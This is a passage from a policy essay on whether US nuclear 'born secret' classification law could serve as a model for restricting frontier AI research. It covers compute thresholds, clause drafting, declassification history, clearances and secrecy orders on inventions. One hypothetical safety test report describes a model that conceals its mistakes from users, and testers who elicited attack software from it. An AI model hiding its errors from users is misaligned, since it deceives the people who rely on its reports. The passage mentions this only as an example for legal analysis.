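- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. That condition could make the permission much less reassuring, because a team that trains a model to read X-rays may find a better way to train models of every kind, and its work would then be restricted.

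A technical body would sort restricted research into two grades. Governments would monitor *controlled* research and make it available for review, and would ban *prohibited* research. The ban would also cover helping with prohibited research, which includes funding, teaching and publishing it.

The draft sets separate limits on training runs, measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the frontier in mid-2025. Developers would need prior approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10^22. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10^23.

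Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Computation can at least be measured, but it is a weak boundary because the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third each year. If that trend continued, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 after a little over four years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can do that much arithmetic in about a week. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. A secrecy law based on a fixed number of operations would weaken in the same way, without the research ban to slow the process.

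The draft cites born secrecy as a precedent for restricting dangerous information in advance. It describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as still in force, although the 1954 Act replaced it. The comparison is more useful on administration. Because private people can create Restricted Data, sometimes by accident, Scher and colleagues argue that someone must decide day to day what the category covers. They say the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons, does this for nuclear information. Their proposed technical body would do the same for AI, with a Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions, and each country would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. They concede that a precedent shows only that governments can set up such a scheme, not that it would succeed.

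The definition gives no figures for "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically", so in practice the division would decide what they meant. It could also propose changes to the definition as the technology changed. If delay posed a security risk, the technical body's director-general could change the boundary immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council, whose first members, the United States and China, could each veto it.

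This solves the problem Congress had in 1954, when it needed a new statute to revise its list of subjects. It also means research could be lawful one day and forbidden the next. The thirty-day limit would create another problem for a secrecy rule, because the restriction would lapse if the two governments failed to agree, and once someone published the method, it could not be made secret again.

### A broad clause and a narrow one

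Suppose that Congress wants to write a born-classified rule for AI and has two versions in front of it. The broad one borrows its shape from the Atomic Energy Act:

> All data concerning the design, training or use of frontier AI models.

The narrow one has two triggers, with figures invented for illustration:

The law would cover the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any unpublished method shown in a test to cut the computation needed to train such a model by at least two-thirds.

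The field as a whole achieves an average reduction of two-thirds each year, so the second trigger is meant to catch any single idea that equals about a year of progress.

Here are five hypothetical items that the law might cover. The first is a published paper on a training method that most laboratories already use. The second is a method that one laboratory has kept secret and that halves the computation for its largest models. The third is the weights of that laboratory's best model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The fourth is a way to cut computation by three-quarters, found on a small university model by a student there who has read only public papers. The fifth is a safety test report on the laboratory's model. It includes the finding that the model conceals its mistakes from users, and the exact instructions testers used to get the model to write working attack software.

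| Item | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Secret, to no purpose | Free |
| Laboratory's unpublished method | Secret | Free, though a rival would want it |
| Weights | Secret | Secret |
| Student's result | Probably secret as soon as she has the idea | Unclear |
| Safety test report | Secret, including the finding that users need | Free, including the attack instructions |

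The broad clause has no exception for published work, so libraries and lecture halls would contain large amounts of classified information from the day it took effect. Officials would have to declassify most of the field's literature before anyone could safely teach it. The word "use" extends the clause further. It would cover a newspaper's review of a chatbot and an office manual on writing prompts, because both contain data concerning the use of a frontier model.

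The clause is broad but might still miss something important. The student tested her method on a small model, so she could argue that her data do not concern a frontier model. An official would reply that any method useful for training frontier models concerns them, and the text supports either reading. Chip designs are probably outside the clause, since they concern the hardware rather than the models. A model also stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but data that were secret from the start would stay secret until someone declassified them. The law would therefore cover a growing amount of information about models that no longer mattered.

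The narrow clause works well for the published paper, but it does not cover the laboratory's method, which halves computation when the clause requires a cut of two-thirds. Ten methods that each cut computation by a sixth would not be secret either, even though together they would reduce it by a factor of about six if their effects multiply. A laboratory could also avoid the second trigger by publishing before it ran the test.

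A narrow clause would still cover some information it should not. Its exception for published material applies to methods but not weights, so if a foreign company released the weights of a model trained above the limit, every American who downloaded them would hold secret data. The limit would also become outdated. If the computation needed to match a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match the laboratory's model after two years with about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The clause would then protect the older weights but not the equally capable newer ones.

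The student's case depends on what a test has to show. She has shown a large saving on a small model, but it may not carry over to a large one. Congress faced a similar question in 1980, when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold the security plans of private nuclear plants. Quist describes how Congress chose the wording. The first version covered information whose release "could have" a significant harmful effect, and members feared that this would allow withholding even when there was not the slightest probability of harm. They rejected "is likely to" because it would have required better than even odds. They settled on "could reasonably be expected to have", which requires some probability of harm but not better than even odds.

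For AI methods, a law that used the word "could" would cover almost any promising idea. A law that used "is likely to" might cover nothing until a company had used a great deal of computing time on a full-scale trial. The middle wording would probably cover the student's result, but only once she had run her experiment and if she recognised what the result meant, and by then she may have described it to many people in her department.

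A drafter could soften either clause with presumptions. The Energy Department's 1998 rules listed fourteen areas of nuclear information presumed unclassified and six presumed classified, unless specific criteria indicated otherwise. The department's revised rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), still treat presumptions as a starting point for the official who decides. An AI law might presume that findings about a model's faults are unclassified and that working instructions for an attack are classified, which would split the safety report sensibly. But someone would still have to decide how the presumptions apply in doubtful cases, and the more such cases there are, the less the law differs from ordinary classification.

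### Unclear rules and revealing ones

If a clause is too broad, people can't tell what they may lawfully say. Courts can treat such vagueness as a constitutional defect, but even if nobody sues, it does harm by leading careful researchers to drop harmless projects while careless ones carry on. The usual remedy is official guidance, but much of the guidance in the nuclear system is also secret. In 1997 the Energy Department had seven guides to what was classified about separating fissile isotopes, and most of its enrichment guides were themselves classified. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group recommended giving the public general, unclassified definitions of the core technologies. It also proposed a "keystone" approach, which would classify only the minimum of key information, because classifying everything that might help an adversary was impractical.

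Precision creates the opposite problem, because a precise enough clause reveals the secret it protects. If a laboratory found a great advantage in training models on a particular kind of data, and Congress made "methods of training on" that kind of data secret, every rival would know to investigate that data. Some secrets consist only of a connection, such as the fact that a weapons site handled a certain material, and a public rule cannot mention the connection without revealing it. The SILEX notice avoided this by referring only to "certain elements", but it still revealed that the government thought part of a private laser process was worth classifying.

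One compromise is to publish a general definition and keep the exact list of covered information classified. A company with cleared staff could read the list, but a student without clearance could not. She could ask an official whether her method was on it, but if the official told her to stop, she would learn that the method probably works.

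## Releasing information and clearing people to use it

Under a born-classified law, a researcher who is unsure whether her result is classified needs an official to release the information before she can publish it, or permission to work with it in secret. The harm the law does therefore depends heavily on how long release and clearance take. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reports the Energy Department's own estimates of the pace of release, made in the mid-1990s. Officials had released all the basic science by 1953 and everything about civilian nuclear power by 1959, but only about half of the information on separating uranium isotopes by 1989 and about half of that on weapon technology by 1993.

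### The first post-war review

The Manhattan Project released its first technical account, the Smyth Report, on August 11, 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Two scientists wrote rules for what it could contain. One criterion was whether a group of fifteen people, no more than five of them senior, could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, thought the report would save a foreign government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security.

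An AI rule could use a similar test, with a given number of chips in place of the college laboratory. This would usefully base the decision on how soon someone else would find the idea, though the official would still be guessing.

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, asked his scientific adviser Richard Tolman for a general policy on releasing information. Tolman assembled seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, and they reported four days after their first meeting began. They sorted the project's topics into those to release at once, release later or keep secret. When to release the second group depended on how likely war was, and how soon. The committee thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

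President Truman approved the policy, and the Army began releasing documents in the spring of 1946. The director responsible for the relevant part of the project first checked each document, partly to protect the government's patents. A scientist who knew the field then reviewed it, and a declassification officer made the final decision. If the director and the reviewer disagreed, a senior reviewer decided.

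The Army had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. In 1947, under the new Commission, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. Much of what the project had kept secret evidently did not need to be secret, although people may have submitted mainly the documents they expected reviewers to approve for release.

### Guides, and a list of what is free

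Reviewers worked from classification guides, which list topics and state whether information about each is secret. Tolman's committee advised against distributing the whole guide because it gave an overall picture of the project, so the Army issued six versions and gave reviewers only the ones they needed.

At first the Army applied the guides rigidly, and nobody could publish an item unless a guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guides were meant to leave details to the reviewers. John Manley, one of the reviewers, wrote in July 1946 that a guide could either be a body of law covering every point or help competent people use their judgment. The Army soon agreed that the guides should do the second. This helped reviewers, but authors still had to ask a reviewer what they could publish.

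In 1948 the Commission issued a *Guide to Unclassified Fields or Topics of Research*, which listed areas where researchers were unlikely to produce anything secret. Once a laboratory had permission to treat its work in a listed field as unclassified, its director could release reports that he judged free of Restricted Data. Quist records that in 1949 more than half of the technical papers published from the Commission's laboratories came out this way, without formal review. From 1952, outside contractors could also start a project as unclassified even if it might produce Restricted Data, as long as it was not meant to.

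I think this catalogue is the part of the nuclear system most worth copying. An AI version might list fields such as medical imaging, or training methods already in textbooks. A student could use it to see where she could work safely, and it would reveal less than a list of secrets. An obvious gap in the catalogue might still attract attention, and a project in a listed field could still produce a general training method.

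The catalogue would also need a rule for foreign publications. In March 1947 the Commission told its reviewers that, for certain topics, the release of information abroad since the previous March did not authorize them to declassify it. Under a similar AI rule, Americans might be unable to discuss a training method that a Chinese laboratory had published online.

### Who decides today, and by what test

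The Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data throughout the government. Under rules still in force in July 2026, its Director of Classification decides whether nuclear information is Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director decides. The Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether Restricted Data can be released. The department puts these decisions into guides, which trained reviewers apply to individual documents. Under the procedures Quist describes, a document normally needs two reviews before release.

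The test for release has changed once. The 1946 Act let the Commission release data that it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". This standard was hard to meet, because almost any technical information might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act instead allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can accept some risk. For data on the military use of weapons, the wording is "unreasonable risk". Energy Department lawyers concluded in 1996 that Congress meant the same thing by both phrases, though Quist is not convinced.

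In 1950 the Commission described another test, for information that was neither basic science nor about weapons. The test was whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. This would suit AI better than a test of harm alone, because published methods help American researchers as well as foreign ones. It would also be harder to apply, since an official can often picture how a particular rival would use a method, but the benefits of publishing it might go to thousands of people who do not yet know they need it.

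The Department of Energy can release Formerly Restricted Data only with the Defense Department's agreement or, failing that, by the President's decision. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, a government advisory body, complained that nobody systematically reviewed such information for release, even though much of it was old and no longer sensitive. An AI statute that gave two departments a say in releasing information would risk the same neglect, since each could wait for the other to begin a review.

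The Act requires officials to review Restricted Data continuously but sets no date by which they must release any of it. Another provision of the U.S. Code bars the Energy Secretary from applying the automatic declassification rules for ordinary secrets if that could release documents containing Restricted Data. This makes sense because a bomb design that is obsolete for the United States may still be very useful to a country trying to build its first bomb.

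The reason applies less well to AI, where newer training methods often replace older ones within a few years. A drafter could make each secret expire after, say, a year unless an official justified an extension in writing. An extension might be justified for instructions on using a model to attack a power grid, but usually not for a superseded training method.

The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group recommended that Congress abolish born classification and let the Energy Secretary designate what counts as Restricted Data. But Congress has kept the old definition.

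### Taking information back

Until 2013, information that moved from Restricted Data to Formerly Restricted Data could not move back. The Energy Department had moved some weapon-design information so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use it under their own security rules. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that some of this information needed stricter protection again. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, a department official had said in 2010 that Formerly Restricted Data included "some of the most sensitive design information". The department could not return this information to the stricter category without an amendment to the Act.

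The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, had wanted the government to abolish the Formerly Restricted Data category. But in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (May 2012), it saw little harm in Chu's request, since the public could read neither Formerly Restricted Data nor Restricted Data. It argued that the change might even help. If the most sensitive information went back to Restricted Data, the government could release the least sensitive and put the rest under ordinary classification. Both departments would have to consent, however, and the federation expected this to require pressure from the White House.

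Congress granted the request in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* reported. Weapon-design information can be returned to the Restricted Data category only if the Energy and Defense departments agree that the original reason for removing it no longer applies or has weakened, that Restricted Data is the better category for it, and that the change serves national security. A similar provision for information about foreign nuclear programmes requires agreement between the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

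The amendment became law in January 2013, seventeen months after Chu's letter, even though the information had been classified throughout and the best-known critics did not object. If an AI agency had to return to Congress for each correction, the information might lose its value before the law changed. It would be better for the original statute to let the agency move information in both directions, and to exclude anything already public. The nuclear rules offer a partial model for the exclusion, since they allow the Director of Classification to classify new information in an already declassified subject unless it has spread widely in the open literature.

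### How companies got access to reactor data

When the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private industry, most of the information companies needed was still secret. The Commission released some of it and let approved companies read more that remained secret.

Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might be useful commercially. The Commission declassified 10,916 of them and lowered another 8,574 to Confidential, the lowest level of classification. It had also created the L clearance, which gave access to Confidential Restricted Data after only a check of government records, so a company could put its engineers to work on the Confidential reports much sooner.

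The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) contains the permit rules, which were still in force in July 2026. A company applies to the Energy Department and describes how it might use the information. A potential use is enough for most Confidential data, but the company must show a need for Secret data. Permits do not cover Top Secret information or anything about the design, manufacture or use of weapons. Even with a permit, each employee who will see the data needs a clearance, which the company pays for.

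The terms are tougher for isotope separation. The permit holder must agree to license to the government, and to other companies at the department's request, any inventions that result from its work under the permit, in return for reasonable royalties. It must also send the department quarterly technical reports.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, offers the 1954 Act as a model for AI because that law opened the field to business under a central federal regulator. This account of the history is fair, but the Act loosened a government monopoly, whereas AI companies already own their methods and models. Under a born-classified law, a permit would mostly restore a company's right to use its own work, subject to conditions. If those conditions resembled the ones for isotope separation, the company might also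 have to license its best training method to a competitor.

### Clearing the people

The nuclear system has two main clearances. A Q clearance gives access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret and requires an investigation similar to the one for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in the government. An L clearance gives access to Confidential Restricted Data, and to Formerly Restricted Data up to Secret. Holders of either clearance must also need the particular information for their work. An AI law might require a Q clearance for the weights and best unpublished methods of a frontier model, and an L clearance for most training code.

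The government can clear large numbers of people. According to Wellerstein, about 92,000 people held a Q clearance in April 2021, many times the number of technical staff at the top AI companies, which Scher and colleagues put at roughly 5,000. A sudden increase in requests is harder to handle. When the armed forces needed many Q clearances for a series of nuclear tests in 1948, the requests flooded the FBI. An AI statute that took effect on a single day would create a similar rush.

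Suppose all 5,000 people needed clearances and the government completed 500 at the end of each month, a rate invented for illustration. The last group would wait ten months, and the average person five and a half. If nobody could work on secret material while waiting, the companies would lose 27,500 person-months of work, or about 2,300 person-years. A real estimate would use the investigating agencies' current figures, including their existing backlog. Congress could avoid most of the loss by letting existing staff continue while they waited, but many of them would then handle secrets before anyone had checked their backgrounds.

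Waiting would not help most foreign researchers. Individuals who are not American citizens cannot apply for a nuclear access permit. An American company that employs them can apply, but the employees would still need clearances, which the government normally gives only to citizens. That restriction excludes permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas.

If Chinese nationals make up 10% of the 5,000, the low end of the double-digit share in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that is 500 people, before counting Indians, Canadians, Europeans and other foreign nationals. Some of them probably helped develop the methods the law would cover. A company could take them off the work, but they would still know the methods, and those who lost their jobs might take that knowledge to a foreign laboratory, which the law is meant to prevent.

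Congress could let non-citizens already in the field keep their access after individual checks, or admit citizens of allied countries. The nuclear Act provides some precedent, since it allows the United States to share certain Restricted Data with other countries under formal agreements. But those agreements are between governments and do little for individuals, such as a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. A lower grade of secrecy might help them more. In 1974 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany classified some of their gas-centrifuge technology as "Restricted", a grade with easier clearance requirements, to help their joint enrichment company commercialise it. The United States created a similar label in 1978 to reduce the cost of building an enrichment plant in Ohio, and abolished it in 2000.

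### How many reviewers an AI rule would need

**The volumes and times in this example are assumptions, not estimates of current AI research.**

Suppose that researchers submit 10,000 AI papers a month, that the law covers 5% of them, and that each covered paper takes eight hours to review. Reviewing those 500 papers would take 4,000 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers working 160 hours a month. To find them, the office would first have to sort all 10,000 papers, which at an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or 62.5 more reviewers. Finding the sensitive papers would take two and a half times as much work as reviewing them.

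| Case | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14,000 | 87.5 |
| Two full reviews of each paper within the law | 18,000 | 112.5 |
| 20% of papers within the law instead of 5% | 26,000 | 162.5 |
| A catalogue of free fields exempts half of all papers, none of them within the law | 9,000 | 56.3 |

The catalogue saves more reviewer time than speeding up full reviews plausibly could. Because its wording is broad, the third case needs nearly twice as many reviewers as the first for the same number of papers.

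A small shortage of staff would quickly cause delays for authors, even if officials made no bad decisions. If the office had 80 reviewers instead of 87.5, it would fall behind by 1,200 hours each month and end the year with a backlog of slightly more than a month's work.

The special review of 1955 and 1956 gives a rough check on the assumed times. If its 35 reviewers worked full-time for ten months, they spent a little under two hours on each report. They were reviewing reports already selected as relevant to industry.

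The Commission tried faster reviewing, and it went badly. In 1971 it began a mass review of old files, partly because of the controversy over the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, about 470 per person per day, and declassified 234,315 of them. Quist notes that each document needed only one review instead of the usual two, and that experts sometimes judged documents outside their own field.

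In May 1978 someone without a clearance found one of these documents, which reportedly contained significant information on weapon design, in the open section of the laboratory's library. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, later put the error rate for documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 at 6%. The Energy Department estimated a rate of between 1% and 3% for the whole programme, and decided to treat everything released under it as classified until someone had reviewed it again.

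In the starting case, suppose reviewers approved half of the 500 papers the law covers each month. If 6% of those approvals were mistakes, they would wrongly release 15 papers a month, and at 1% they would release two or three. A librarian may be able to take a report off a shelf before anybody copies it, but a paper posted online reaches rivals within hours.

The example also leaves out most of what a company writes. Code, internal messages and experiment records could all contain secrets before anyone drafted a paper, and the company would need its own trained reviewers to mark this material. Good reviewers would be scarce, because sometimes only a specialist can see that a harmless-looking passage reveals a secret. Staffing an office of 88 reviewers would mean trying to recruit some of the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier work.

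## What happens to research and inventions outside government

Government contractors accept secrecy rules when they sign their contracts, but the nuclear rule also covers people who have signed no agreement with the government. Officials confronted private researchers with this rule in at least four well-known cases between the 1960s and 2001.

### Private gas centrifuges

In the 1960s, four companies stopped their private centrifuge research at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. A centrifuge that enriches uranium produces special nuclear material, so on the Commission's reading of the statute, whatever the companies learned about it was Restricted Data, even if they had started from published physics. The Commission therefore did not have to accuse them of using government secrets. The companies could still work on newer ways of separating isotopes, but they had to give up centrifuges,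 while the government's own centrifuge programme continued.

The ban lasted until the early 1970s, when the government let companies back into the field under access permits because it wanted industry to build the next enrichment plants.

The ban's effect is hard to judge. Pakistan built its first centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, so keeping four American companies out of the field did not stop the technology from spreading. But if more companies had held centrifuge designs, there would have been more places to steal them from.

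### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, of Ann Arbor, Michigan, got better terms. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, hoped to generate electricity by firing lasers at pellets of hydrogen fuel, and he funded the research privately from about 1969. The physicist behind the idea, Keith Brueckner, advised the Atomic Energy Commission and held a security clearance. The Commission objected that the physics was too close to that of the hydrogen bomb and that Brueckner had drawn on his government work. The company maintained that the ideas were his own.

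In the early 1970s KMS and the Commission agreed that the company could continue at its own expense, under the Commission's security rules. In May 1974 KMS detected neutrons, a sign of fusion, from a pellet that its laser had compressed, apparently before the much larger government laboratories did. But the company was running out of money. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in March 1975 while testifying to Congress. KMS then relied largely on government contracts until it lost the main one around 1990.

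The secrecy rules did not prevent KMS's best result. They probably made it harder for the company to raise money, since investors without clearances could not examine the work. But laser fusion was decades away from producing electricity, and openness would not have changed that. KMS is also a poor test of how the rule affects outsiders, because Brueckner had a clearance and already had a duty to protect government secrets.

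### The Princeton term paper

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate with no clearance or sponsor, wrote a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb. He used public sources, including declassified government documents. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave the paper an A.

Popular retellings say that the FBI took Phillips's paper and that the government classified it, but they are weak evidence of a formal decision to classify it. The born-secret rule makes the question harder to settle because, read literally, it made any weapon design in the paper secret as soon as Phillips wrote it. The department began requiring written decisions only in 1998, so the absence of one from 1976 would prove little.

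Phillips stayed free to talk about what he had done. He gave interviews, published a book about the episode in 1978 and later ran for Congress. Keeping the paper unpublished may have protected its details, but newspapers had already reported that a student could attempt such a design from library sources.

### SILEX

The best-documented case is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) names the two companies involved, Silex Systems of Australia and USEC of the United States. USEC supported the Australian scientists from 1996 to 2002, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser uranium enrichment returns from the dead*. The department called the information "privately generated", but the United States government owned USEC until selling it in 1998, so for about two years some of the money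 came from a government corporation.

Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the government had not used the Atomic Energy Act in this way for more than twenty years, and called the decision a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech. Secrecy News later corrected a statement that SILEX was the only such case. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Energy Department's classification office, remembered at least one more, involving a different laser method. Even a specialist newsletter could miss one of these decisions, so the few famous cases may not be a complete list.

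The companies could continue their work under two countries' secrecy rules. The United States and Australia signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000, and both governments classified the technology in June 2001, according to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a company account. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant using SILEX in Wilmington, North Carolina. Arms control advocates, including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), had opposed the plant because they feared the process would help other countries make weapons material, as FAS reported at the time.

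General Electric-Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant. Global Laser Enrichment, the company now developing the process, agreed in 2016 to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department for a possible successor plant in Paducah, Kentucky. In July 2021, after twenty years of secrecy, there was still no commercial plant, and the company was still sending classified papers to both the department and the nuclear regulator (Global Laser Enrichment, 2021). Weak demand for enriched uranium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 explains some of the delay, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the secrecy rules.

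### What the current regulation promises

Part 1045 of the Energy Department's regulations gives private researchers some protection. If the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides that private information is Restricted Data, the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not describe the information, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. An earlier version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), already included these duties.

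The Department of Energy's regulation also adds a test of harm that the statute's definition lacks. New information can become Restricted Data only if its release "must reasonably be expected to cause undue risk" to defence and security. Officials consider whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist, and whether knowledgeable people could easily see it for themselves. They must also consider the benefits of publication, including education and economic growth. They may not classify information to restrain competition, which matters to a company whose rival is a government contractor.

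Some of the protection is weaker than it looks. The Director of Classification cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but the rule mentions only the director, and the Secretary makes the decision for private information. The section on private information sets no deadline for that decision and offers no compensation. It also gives no instructions for how a researcher should treat her work while she waits, beyond the general presumption of secrecy for new information.

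Anyone may write to the department with questions about its classification policies. The director tries to answer within 60 days, and the rules forbid retribution against people who ask. But a letter is a poor way to find out whether a discovery is secret, because the writer would have to describe the discovery.

A regulation is also easier to remove than a statute. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which would have made Part 1045 expire in five years unless the department extended it. The measure was issued under a presidential order that applied to energy rules in general. The department withdrew the measure on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect, because of public objections. One commenter complained that rules could lapse automatically even if the department never held the consultations it had promised. According to Foley & Lardner's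 *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an identical proposal was still pending that month.

If Part 1045 ever lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act would still make "all data" on the listed subjects secret, but the requirements for a personal decision by the Secretary, public notice and a test of harm would disappear. Anyone drafting an AI law who wants these protections should therefore put them in the statute.

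### Patents on nuclear inventions

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions that are useful solely in using special nuclear material or atomic energy in an atomic weapon. An invention that also has civilian uses can be patented, but the patent gives its owner no rights over the invention's use in weapons.

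The Act requires people who make certain nuclear inventions to report them to the government within 180 days, unless they have already described them in a patent application. It also provides for a Patent Compensation Board, which considers claims for compensation and royalties. An inventor who cannot get either may apply for an award, and officials then consider how useful and novel the invention is, what it cost to develop, and how much government money went into it. These provisions mainly address the loss of patent rights, but a company that never wanted a patent may have lost its whole business.

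The ban on patents covers only inventions useful "solely" in a bomb. That limit makes sense for bomb parts with no other use. Hardly any AI training method would meet the same test, because a method that improves a model for planning attacks will usually improve one for writing software too. An AI law that copied the ban would stop almost no patents, and if it dropped the word "solely", it would apply to most of the industry.

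### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions of every kind. Unlike the born-classified rule, it takes effect only after someone applies for a patent and an official objects.

Patent officials screen all applications against a list of sensitive technologies supplied by defence agencies, and send any matches to those agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. Of the three types of order, the mildest still lets the inventor file in certain foreign countries. The second covers classified information, and the third is a general ban on disclosure that officials mostly impose on members of the public.

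A secrecy order lasts for a year, and officials can renew it any number of times. During a war or national emergency, it stays in force without renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that kept orders in force for nearly three decades, so yearly renewals began only in 1979, according to *Invention Secrecy Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years. An inventor who files abroad without permission can also lose the American patent application.

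Inventors can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the harm it does and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the agency and the inventor cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can then sue for the rest. Critics often misread the Act as letting the government keep a quarter of what it owes.

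Proving the loss is much harder, because an inventor who was forbidden to sell anything has no sales to show a judge. James Constant, a Californian who worked on radar tracking, was under a secrecy order from 1969 to 1971, and in 1982 the courts denied him damages. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had devised a defence against heat-seeking missiles, did better. The government put their work under secrecy in 2009, and FBI agents came to their home to warn them against disclosing it. They spent five years on appeals and then sued, and the government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before any trial. Wellerstein called this a rare case. The settlement let the government avoid a ruling on whether the orders were constitutional.

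### How many inventions are secret

The latest total is 6,543 secrecy orders in force in the 2025 fiscal year, according to both the video discussion *Your patent sucks* and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online analysis whose figures run into 2025. The video also gives 18 new orders on private inventors, while the analysis lists 102 new orders overall and 30 removals. Neither source is official, but their numbers fit exactly with the patent office's count for the year before, which Aftergood reproduces in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

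| Fiscal year | New orders | On private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

New secrecy orders jumped to 356 in 2024. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them, and the patent office counted none as private. Over all six years, private inventors received about one new order in eight.

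The low number of orders lifted is more worrying. In 2025 officials released fewer than one in 200 of the orders in force at the start of the year. Even inventors whose orders end may have little left to protect. When FAS (2018) asked whether any of the inventions released that year had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one. Some inventors may have lost interest, and others may have received patents later, but yearly renewal does not ensure that most orders end while the inventions still matter.

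Secrecy also seems to reduce how much other inventors build on the work. Kris Yotam's wiki cites research in which inventions kept secret for a few months were about 15% less likely to receive citations, and those kept secret for five years received 45% fewer. Citations did not recover afterwards. A military invention might attract fewer citations anyway, so these estimates depend on how well the researchers matched secret inventions with open ones.

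The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who seek patents, so it doesn't cover an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret. A born-classified law would cover the method even if the company never applied for a patent. Unless Congress also wrote a right to compensation into the law, the company would have fewer clear remedies than an inventor under a secrecy order.

### An AI company on the first day

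Suppose a company sells access to a frontier AI model. It has research offices in San Francisco and London and rents its data centres from a cloud provider. A new law then immediately classifies its unpublished training methods.

Most of the company's research staff already know things they have no clearance to know. A secrecy order handles this sensibly by letting people who already knew about an invention keep discussing it with each other. But they may not tell anyone else, "including any employee of the principals", so the team cannot grow. In a hypothetical company where 60 people knew a method and a fifth of them left each year, about 31 would remain after three years. A real company would see the same kind of decline. An AI law could avoid this by giving new recruits clearance as they arrive.

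Recruitment would also suffer because the company could not tell an uncleared candidate exactly what the job involved, and an engineer who wanted to leave could not describe her best work to the next employer. Many researchers also want credit for what they discover. To address this, the physicists who reviewed papers on fission in 1940 chose to show a sensitive paper to a small group and publish it later with its original date. Quist notes that scientific journals had already accepted a similar idea in 1939. An AI agency could easily offer the same, although a date on an old paper is worth less in a field where people change jobs every few years.

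Investors would have to buy shares in companies whose methods they could not inspect. An existing shareholder might learn only that the government had classified part of the company's technology, much as readers of the SILEX notice did. Some investors would take this as proof that the technology was valuable. Others would worry that the company could never license it, and foreign investors would have the most reason to leave. The company could hire cleared advisers to examine its methods for investors, but the investors would have to accept the advisers' conclusions without seeing the reasons for them.

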